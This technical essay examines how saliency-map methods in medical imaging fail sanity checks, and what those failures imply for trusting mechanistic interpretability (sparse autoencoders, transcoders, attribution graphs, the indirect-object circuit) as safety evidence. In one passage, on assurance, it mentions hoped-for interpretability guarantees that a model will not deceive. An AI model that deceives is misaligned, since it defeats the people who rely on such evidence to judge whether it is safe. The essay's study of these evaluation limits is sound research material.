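# What the failures of saliency maps in medical imaging warn about mechanistic interpretability as safety evidence

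## How heatmaps and circuit findings are made

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an overlay that shows how important each pixel or region of an image supposedly is to a neural network's prediction. Medical imaging researchers began using them in the 2010s, largely to show doctors which part of a scan a computer's diagnosis was based on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who work mainly on language models, try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. They report their findings as features (patterns of internal activity that stand for concepts) and circuits (subsets of the network's components that carry out a particular behaviour).

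Heatmaps and circuits both come from running a separate procedure on a trained network that nobody designed to be legible, and people offer both as reasons to trust that network. The record of heatmaps in medicine is therefore a natural precedent for anyone who wants to base a safety decision on features and circuits. How well the precedent applies depends on how each kind of evidence is produced.

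### From a radiograph to a heatmap

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical medical classifier, a 121-layer network trained on 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with disease labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. The network takes in an X-ray shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, or about 50,000 positions. Each layer slides small filters over the grid it receives and passes the results through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One filter's output across the whole image is a feature map, which shows where that filter's pattern appears. A weighted sum at the end gives a single score, and a sigmoid function converts it into a probability of pneumonia.

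The training labels record whether a patient has pneumonia but not where it is, so researchers have to extract any information about location from the trained network.

The oldest recipe for this is the plain gradient map, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ were a linear function of the image, every pixel would have one fixed weight, and the size of the weight would be its importance. Deep networks are far from linear, but near any given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates them:

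$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The heatmap shows $|w|$ at each pixel. It costs one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-pixel model to show what a gradient map measures. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so that the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$. With weights 3 and −1 and the image (1, 2), the score is 1 and the map is (3, −1). The map changes with the weights, as it should, but it is the same for every image. The gradient measures how the score would move if a pixel changed slightly, which differs from how much the pixel contributed. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (3, −2), which is closer to each pixel's contribution and adds up to the score.

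Gradients have a worse problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain map assigns no importance to the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline image $x'$, walks in a straight line to the real image $x$, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

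$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line are enough to estimate the average slope.

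Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for photographs. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with this baseline a black pixel gets zero attribution regardless of how the network uses it. Air appears dark on a chest X-ray, and in a pneumothorax, air collects around a collapsed lung. A classifier could depend heavily on that dark region while the map gives it almost no attribution.

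Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass itself. An ordinary gradient travelling back through a ReLU survives only where the unit was active on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation adds a condition, that the returning signal must itself be positive:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[z^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

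Here $R$ is the signal moving backwards and $z^l$ is the input to the ReLU. If each pixel of the toy model passes through a ReLU, then $f = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (1, 2) the gradient is still (3, −1), but guided backpropagation returns (3, 0), so the map no longer shows the pixel that counts as evidence against the diagnosis. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the true gradient. They recommend the method largely because it produces sharper pictures.

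Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), leaves the pixels alone and works on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each map's $Z$ positions to get one weight per map, then adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

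Suppose one feature map is active over the base of the left lung and has weight 2, while another is active at the collarbone and has weight −1. The final ReLU removes the collarbone and keeps the lung. The resulting map is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image, and interpolation makes the published heatmap look smooth. CheXNet's heatmaps come from class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which takes the weights from the network's last layer: $M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} f_k$. On networks built to allow this, the two methods' maps differ only in scale and in Grad-CAM's removal of negative values.

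Two add-ons are common in the literature. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get fine detail. SmoothGrad, which works with any type of map, averages the maps made from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

The toy model has now received the scores (3, −1), (3, −2) and (3, 0) for the same function at the same input, all correctly calculated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain why this has to happen. One prediction must be divided among as many unknown scores as there are pixels, so infinitely many divisions fit. Extra axioms such as completeness narrow the choice without settling it. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits everything to $x_1$, while a rival method from the economics of cost-sharing gives each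 input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" says the researchers turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. If a heatmap highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, either the classifier depends on the marker or the map is wrong, and the map alone is not enough to determine which.

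### Features and attribution graphs

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. The two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process it within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). The numbers that an input produces inside the network are called its activations.

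The usual view is that single neurons are a poor unit for reading these activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, put the difficulty as a tendency of neurons to respond to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning directions in the space of activations, and the standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), with the common choice of a linear decoder:

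$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad h \approx \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each column $d_i$ of $W_d$ is a dictionary direction, and $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. There are many more features than there are numbers in $h$, so without some restriction the problem would have endless solutions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity,

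$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

while the language model itself stays frozen. Some later versions drop the penalty and simply keep the few largest activations.

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Both 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduce it exactly. The first has a total activity of 2.8 and the second has a total of 2, so the autoencoder selects the single diagonal feature. This preference for sparse answers comes from the analyst, so the result doesn't show whether the network itself uses the diagonal.

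An SAE describes a state of the network and leaves out how one state leads to the next. The transcoder, which Dunefsky and colleagues developed, goes after that missing step. It has the same architecture, but it learns to imitate an MLP layer: it takes the layer's input $x$ and tries to match the layer's output, with the loss $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. Because the middle of a transcoder is a short list of active features, the influence of feature $i$ in one layer on feature $i'$ in a later layer (at the same token, and leaving attention aside) has a simple form:

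$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_{i'}\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction the earlier feature writes, and $e_{i'}$ is the direction the later feature reads. The first factor depends on the current text, while the second depends only on the weights and is therefore the same for every text.

People then have to judge what a feature means, normally from the passages that activate it most or from a calculated ranking of the tokens that would increase its activation. For one feature in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, and they concluded that it generally fires on Polish surnames. That is a fair reading, but *oglu* is a Turkish ending and *chenko* a Ukrainian one, so another analyst might have written "surname endings from Turkey to Poland".

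An attribution graph puts these pieces together for a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, researchers build a replacement model by swapping the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model for a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers, and then trace which features drive which. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, set out the arithmetic for the simpler version with one transcoder per layer. They freeze every nonlinear part of the model (the attention patterns, the normalisation factors, the ReLUs) at the values it takes on the prompt, which makes everything else linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is then

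$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target with respect to the source. The incoming edges add up exactly to the target's value. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, $e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$, goes into the graph as an error node with no interpretation. The researchers prune the weak edges, group similar features under one label, and end up with a diagram small enough to read.

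This formula multiplies an activation by a derivative, so it is gradient-times-input with features in place of pixels. Its exact sum corresponds to completeness in integrated gradients. An attribution graph is therefore an attribution method. It has two advantages over a heatmap. It shows intermediate steps that can be inspected, and its linear account is exact because the model is frozen, whereas a heatmap only approximates. That exactness holds only for the frozen replacement model on one prompt. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later worked on. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

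### Intervening on the network

Circuit researchers can also change something inside the network, and they rely heavily on such interventions. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that information an analyst can decode from a network's activations may play no part in what the network does. For example, an analyst could perfectly predict the future tokens of a model that always outputs the even numbers in order, even though the model does no planning.

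In an example from Hanna and Ameisen, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues the words "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The attribution graph contains features for *accountant*, a word the model has not yet produced, and these feed into features that favour "an". To check this, Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero in cases the models got right, and multiplied them by five in cases the models got wrong. Where the right article was "an", zeroing the features lowered its probability and multiplying them raised it.

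The crudest form of ablation sets a component to zero. The component may never be zero in normal operation, so many researchers instead use its average over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation) or its value on another randomly chosen input (resampling). Activation patching is more targeted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. A clean run processes the original prompt and stores all the activations. A corrupt run processes an altered prompt that lacks the crucial information. In the patched run, the researcher copies one component's activation from one run into the other and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary (noising), and putting a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient (denoising). Judging how far these experiments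 support causal claims is harder than the procedure suggests.

### One circuit from start to finish

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John got to the shop, John handed a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and scored the model by logit difference, which is its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

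The scoring method affects results even on a task this simple. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since the model also gives probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because its answers are single tokens and its templates are easy to vary. It reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because its scoring considers more than the two names.

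GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At each position in the text, a head distributes attention over the earlier positions and copies information from them. Wang and colleagues made their corrupt prompts by keeping the grammar and putting in three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then worked backwards from the output with a refinement called path patching, which swaps a head's contribution only along chosen routes.

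The researchers first looked for heads that act directly on the output. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads, which they called name mover heads, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers fed names directly through each head's weights, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

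Another round of patching found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from "John" by changing what they search for. These are called S-inhibition heads (S for subject). They rely on other heads that are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has already occurred, and where. From input to output, the circuit is a short algorithm: find the names, remove the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The full account has 26 heads in seven classes, including some that make the right answer less likely and some backups that take over when the main name movers are disabled.

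To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head outside it by its average over the corrupt sentences, and measured the logit difference again. Write $F(M)$ for the full model's average and $F(C)$ for the circuit's. Then

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46,$$

which is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. This is a faithfulness score. The MLP layers kept running throughout, so the 87% belongs to 26 heads plus all of the MLPs.

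Wang and colleagues did not think the faithfulness score was enough. If a network has two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the job, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would miss the other. They therefore add completeness, which here means that the circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same components are removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. They also ask for minimality, meaning that each component makes a real difference once some suitable set of others is removed.

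### Looking right and being right

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person looking at it, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. It can be either one without the other, and evidence of plausibility is much easier to collect.

The CheXNet paper supports its heatmaps with a page of example X-rays, captioned by a practising radiologist. In one caption, the radiologist writes that the model identifies a nodule in the lower left lung. But the radiologist could verify only that the patient had a nodule there and that the map was bright there. The classifier could have reached its answer another way while the map was still bright over the nodule, and the caption would have been the same. Adebayo and colleagues complain more generally that visual appeal often guided the development of saliency methods, and they propose comparing the maps with those from randomised networks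 as a first check.

Selvaraju and colleagues distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its readability. They define faithfulness as how accurately the explanation describes the function the model has learned, and they expect it to trade off against readability, since the only completely faithful explanation of a deep network is the whole network. To check faithfulness, they covered patches of the image, recorded how much the model's score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap.

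In circuit research, faithfulness has a narrower meaning, which is that the circuit on its own reproduces the model's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. The 87% above measures this, and it is more evidence than the CheXNet captions offer. But it supports only the selection of the 26 heads, not names such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition", which give readers most of their understanding of the circuit. A circuit can score very high on faithfulness even if the roles assigned to its heads are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested several of those roles in separate experiments and listed checks they had no time to do.

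### What people use explanations for

How much faithfulness an explanation needs depends on what hangs on it.

The least demanding use is forming hypotheses. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for this kind of work, discovering unknowns. Wang and colleagues used a circuit this way in a follow-up. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the correct name should make it err more often. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct name, again, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The experiment tested the circuit's prediction against the model's behaviour, so a wrong circuit would have wasted only an afternoon.

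Debugging asks for somewhat more. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search, and it did worse on new images than they had hoped. Grad-CAM maps were bright over faces and hairstyles. They went back to the training data, found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the size of each class the same. Accuracy on a more balanced test set went from 82% to 90%. Here too something outside the explanation had the last word: they could count the photographs, and they could retrain and test again. (It is also a case where the useful map was the implausible one. Nobody thinks that hair makes a nurse.)

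Assurance means giving decision-makers an explanation as evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. The explanation may be part of a safety case, a developer's structured argument that the system is safe. The boldest version, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls enumerative safety, would list all of a model's features and explain its computations in terms of them, and so guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. The paper describes this as an "ambitious dream", which seems right.

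Assurance needs the strongest evidence of the three, because there is no outside test to check the explanation against. If a good experiment could settle whether the system is safe, the decision maker would rely on the experiment. Explanations are needed for what tests can't cover, such as inputs nobody has tried or behaviour that a model might show only after release. An attribution graph covers one prompt and the name-mover circuit covers 15 templates, so a claim about "all circumstances" goes far beyond what either covers. The claim is also usually a negative one, that nothing dangerous is there.

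It is hard to use an explanation method to show that a model has no serious faults. Suppose a method exposes half of all serious faults and never raises a false alarm. That would be very useful for debugging, but if one model in ten has a serious fault and the method finds nothing in a given model, the chance that the model has one falls only from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. For the chance to fall to 0.1%, the method would have to catch about 99% of such faults, and someone would have to know that it does.

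## Heatmaps that stay the same when the network is randomised

The check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed works even if nobody knows what the correct heatmap looks like. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so overwriting them with random numbers makes its predictions useless, and any map of the reasons behind those predictions should change too. The randomised network is a null model, a system that certainly lacks the mechanism in question.

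### The two tests

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network in three ways. They re-initialised every layer at once. They also re-initialised the layers in a cascade, from the output layer down towards the input, and produced a new map after each step. Finally, they re-initialised single layers and left the rest trained, to see how much a map depends on each layer alone.

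Their main network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The cascade through it took 17 steps. They also used small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a bell curve with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

The other test shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. Adebayo and colleagues trained the small networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising, and it performs at chance on new images. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that has learned to recognise digits.

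They compared the maps using several measures. Spearman rank correlation is high when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, and they calculated it with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Another measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. All of these measures are near zero when one map is pure noise.

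The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed both tests. Integrated gradients had a mixed result on photographs. The rank correlation fell almost to zero once the last layer was randomised, but the SSIM stayed well above zero and the outline of the object remained visible. For an X-ray from a children's bone-age competition, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one were "virtually indistinguishable".

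A programming error may explain part of that. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept guided backpropagation maps identical even after the randomisation had reached the early layers. Without the bug, the maps do change at that point, but they still stay the same when only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, is randomised.

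### Why a map can ignore the weights

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. A network with a single convolutional layer shows how a gradient can act as an edge detector. Its input is a long row of pixels with the values 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8 in the middle, continuing in the same way on both sides. The network applies a filter with the arbitrary weights (−1, 3, −1) at every position, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs.

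In the flat stretches the filter returns a positive number, so every pixel there has the gradient −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. At the last 2 before the step, the filter returns −2 + 6 − 8 = −4, which the ReLU turns into zero. That removes one term from the gradients of that pixel and its two neighbours, so the map across the step is 1, 2, −2, 2, 1. The map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

The edges in a chest X-ray outline the ribs, heart, diaphragm and any dense patch in the lung. An edge map therefore looks anatomically sensible, and it will often be bright near a visible lesion. A reader who already trusts the classifier can easily mistake these edges for the features it used, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a risk of confirmation bias.

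In integrated gradients, the image enters the map more directly, through the factor $x_i - x'_i$ (image minus baseline). Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the cascade on Inception with and without this factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM with the original map was roughly half as high. They recommend that users always compare the two versions, which takes little extra work and seems like good advice.

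Guided backpropagation has no such factor, so it needs a different explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that in a random network with one convolutional layer, it approximately recovers the input image. Let $y$ be a small patch of the image, $w_i$ the random filters, and $v_i$ the random weights that connect each filter to the class score. For a large number of filters,

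$$\sum_i \max(v_i, 0)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]\;w_i \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times y.$$

The forward ReLU keeps only the filters that have a positive dot product with the patch $y$, and the backward rule keeps only positive multipliers. When many such filters are added together, their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel, leaving a sum that points along $y$.

In a small example, the patch is (1, 1) and the four filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Only the first two filters are active. If their multipliers are both 1, the sum is (1, 1), which is the patch. The plain gradient can also have negative multipliers, and with 1 and −1 the sum is (1, −1), which does not resemble the patch. The choice of class affects only the multipliers $v_i$, and with enough filters almost any set of positive multipliers gives the same picture.

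The recovery works well because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimated that a close match needs at most about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. When they replaced the small filters with units that each cover the whole image, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 filters had.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial. Training makes the convolutional layers pass some patches, such as those with edges, and block others, so the background fades. But in VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the maps looked nearly the same whether the dense layers at the top had trained or random weights. Nie and colleagues also made a change to a photograph of a panda that a person would not notice, but that led the network to classify it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map still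 showed the panda.

Sixt and colleagues found another cause, which affects a family of methods that includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods start from the class score and divide it among the neurons of each layer, working backwards to the input. In a common version, each neuron's share is divided only among the inputs that contributed positively to it. Each backward step then multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank one, so multiplying any vector by it gives nearly the same direction.

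Suppose that every layer has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the backward pass starts from (1, 0) for one diagnosis and from (0, 1) for another. After one layer the vectors are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After five they are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two diagnoses have practically the same map. In VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

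Of the modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT passed. Its rules let positive and negative relevance mix. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence that the lack of mixing causes the failure. Other researchers had used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues think this may be acceptable, because local detail predicts the disease and the whole brain is affected, so the scans contain little conflicting evidence. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a chest X-ray with two possible findings.

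In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain guided backpropagation and LRP with one theory. Both methods discard negative terms at each layer, which pulls the map towards the input image. Randomising the weights doesn't disturb this process, but the theory predicts that deleting most of them should. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 0.25% of the inputs to the dense layers and a single row and column of each convolutional filter, the maps lost much of their content. So these maps do depend on the weights to some extent.

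Zheng and colleagues also interpret the maps more generously than earlier researchers did, as showing which input information the network uses. That reading is defensible for the early layers of a trained network, but it does little to help a doctor who wants to know why the network's answer was pneumonia.

### When the images decide the result

A method can also fail the test through no fault of its own. In MNIST the digit is the only thing in the image. A good map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too, since there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding: the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses to compare the maps. They propose averaging over tasks $t$,

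$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ a random network. A clear difference on one plausible task is then normally enough for a pass.

They designed tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to distinguish whole digits from cut ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. A third used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation passed in every task. Its maps differed clearly from those of random networks, and in the tasks with two objects they highlighted the object that determined the label.

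These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But they don't isolate the upper layers, and they are compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because guided backpropagation does depend on the filters, and a network that has to ignore baboons may learn filters that block patches of baboon. The panda experiment is more relevant to a clinical reader because the network's answer changed while the network and the map stayed the same.

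The type of model matters as well. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four methods on three object detectors and scored by eye how much the maps changed under randomisation. All four methods scored 7 with a detector called EfficientDet-D0, but guided backpropagation scored 1 with Faster R-CNN. They conclude that the result depends more on the model than on the method, but they used only 15 images. Part of the difference arises because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so the extra rule in guided backpropagation never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient.

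The results are different again for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the cascade on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. Integrated gradients passed with or without multiplication by the input. Researchers get one score per word by adding up the scores of the numbers that represent it. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern remains.

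### What randomisation leaves in place

Guided backpropagation does well on a different kind of test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image one after another and measured how much the classifier's output fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

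They blame the randomisation test, and first of all its use of SSIM. One factor in the SSIM formula for two maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. Low similarity counts as success, so noise gets the best possible score. Imagine a program that uses the network's weights as the seed of a random-number generator and prints the resulting static as its heatmap. It would do splendidly in the cascade. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which helps explain why the plain gradient does so well.

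SSIM can also overstate how similar two maps are. When Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised Faster R-CNN, its maps filled with a regular checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM even though the maps had changed.

Binder and colleagues also object to starting the randomisation at the top. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their weights, and $g$ for the random layers above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it whatever $g$ is, so a correct map must leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation. The problem is worse in networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should hardly change.

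Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more is at most about 3%. Zheng and colleagues doubt that this explains much. When they propagated relevance back from only the weakest tenth of the active neurons in the upper layers of VGG-16, they got the same maps as from the strongest tenth.

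The high scores in the blurring test don't vindicate guided backpropagation either. According to Zheng and colleagues, the bright pixels in its maps are the ones that activate many neurons, so removing them would disrupt almost any decision. Binder and colleagues themselves concede that blurring is an imperfect criterion and produces partly implausible images. They accept that a map should depend on the weights, but want the randomisation test to give only a yes or no, not rank the methods that pass.

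The result also depends on whether the map's signs are kept. Suppose a map assigns the scores (5, −1, 0) to three pixels, and after randomisation it assigns (−5, 1, 0). The evidence has reversed, but without the signs the two maps are identical. Binder and colleagues report that integrated gradients passes the cascading randomisation test when the signs are kept, as two of its inventors had pointed out in 2018.

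Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. One averages the results over many noisy copies of the input, which reduces the effect of noise in the maps. The other drops the comparison of maps altogether and measures how complex each map is, using a quantity such as entropy. In the notation of *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), the score is

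$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))},$$

where $\Phi$ is the map, $\xi$ its complexity, $f$ the trained network and $f_R$ a fully random one. As *REPEAT* (2024) explains, a trained network should give a focused map and a random one a scattered map, so a high positive score is good.

This version would catch the program that prints static, since its two maps are equally complex and the score is about zero. It would probably not catch guided backpropagation, because Nie and colleagues found that the method recovers the whole image from a random VGG-16 but only selected patches from a trained one, which makes the random network's map more complex.

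Researchers still run the original test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the cascade but deliberately leaves out SSIM, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one complementary diagnostic.

### What a pass and a fail mean

*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on crop disease, gives an example of a partial failure. It reports the rank correlation between maps from a trained network and maps from increasingly randomised copies of it, averaged over 40 photographs of apple leaves.

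| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Randomising the layer that outputs the disease label and the block before it barely changed SmoothGrad's maps. Yet in the same study SmoothGrad pointed at the lesions more often than Grad-CAM did, so it would look better to anyone checking the maps against the visible disease, even though it depended less on the classifier. If Binder and colleagues are right that a difference of this kind can come from noise, the gap between 0.39 and 0.75 doesn't make Grad-CAM the more faithful method.

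A failure like this one means that, on images of this kind, the map would look much the same if the top layers had learned nothing, so its appearance is no evidence of what they learned. This holds only if the randomisation changed the network's output and the task allows for a different map. The failure does not show whether the classifier is any good, and the method may still respond to the weights on other tasks or in lower layers.

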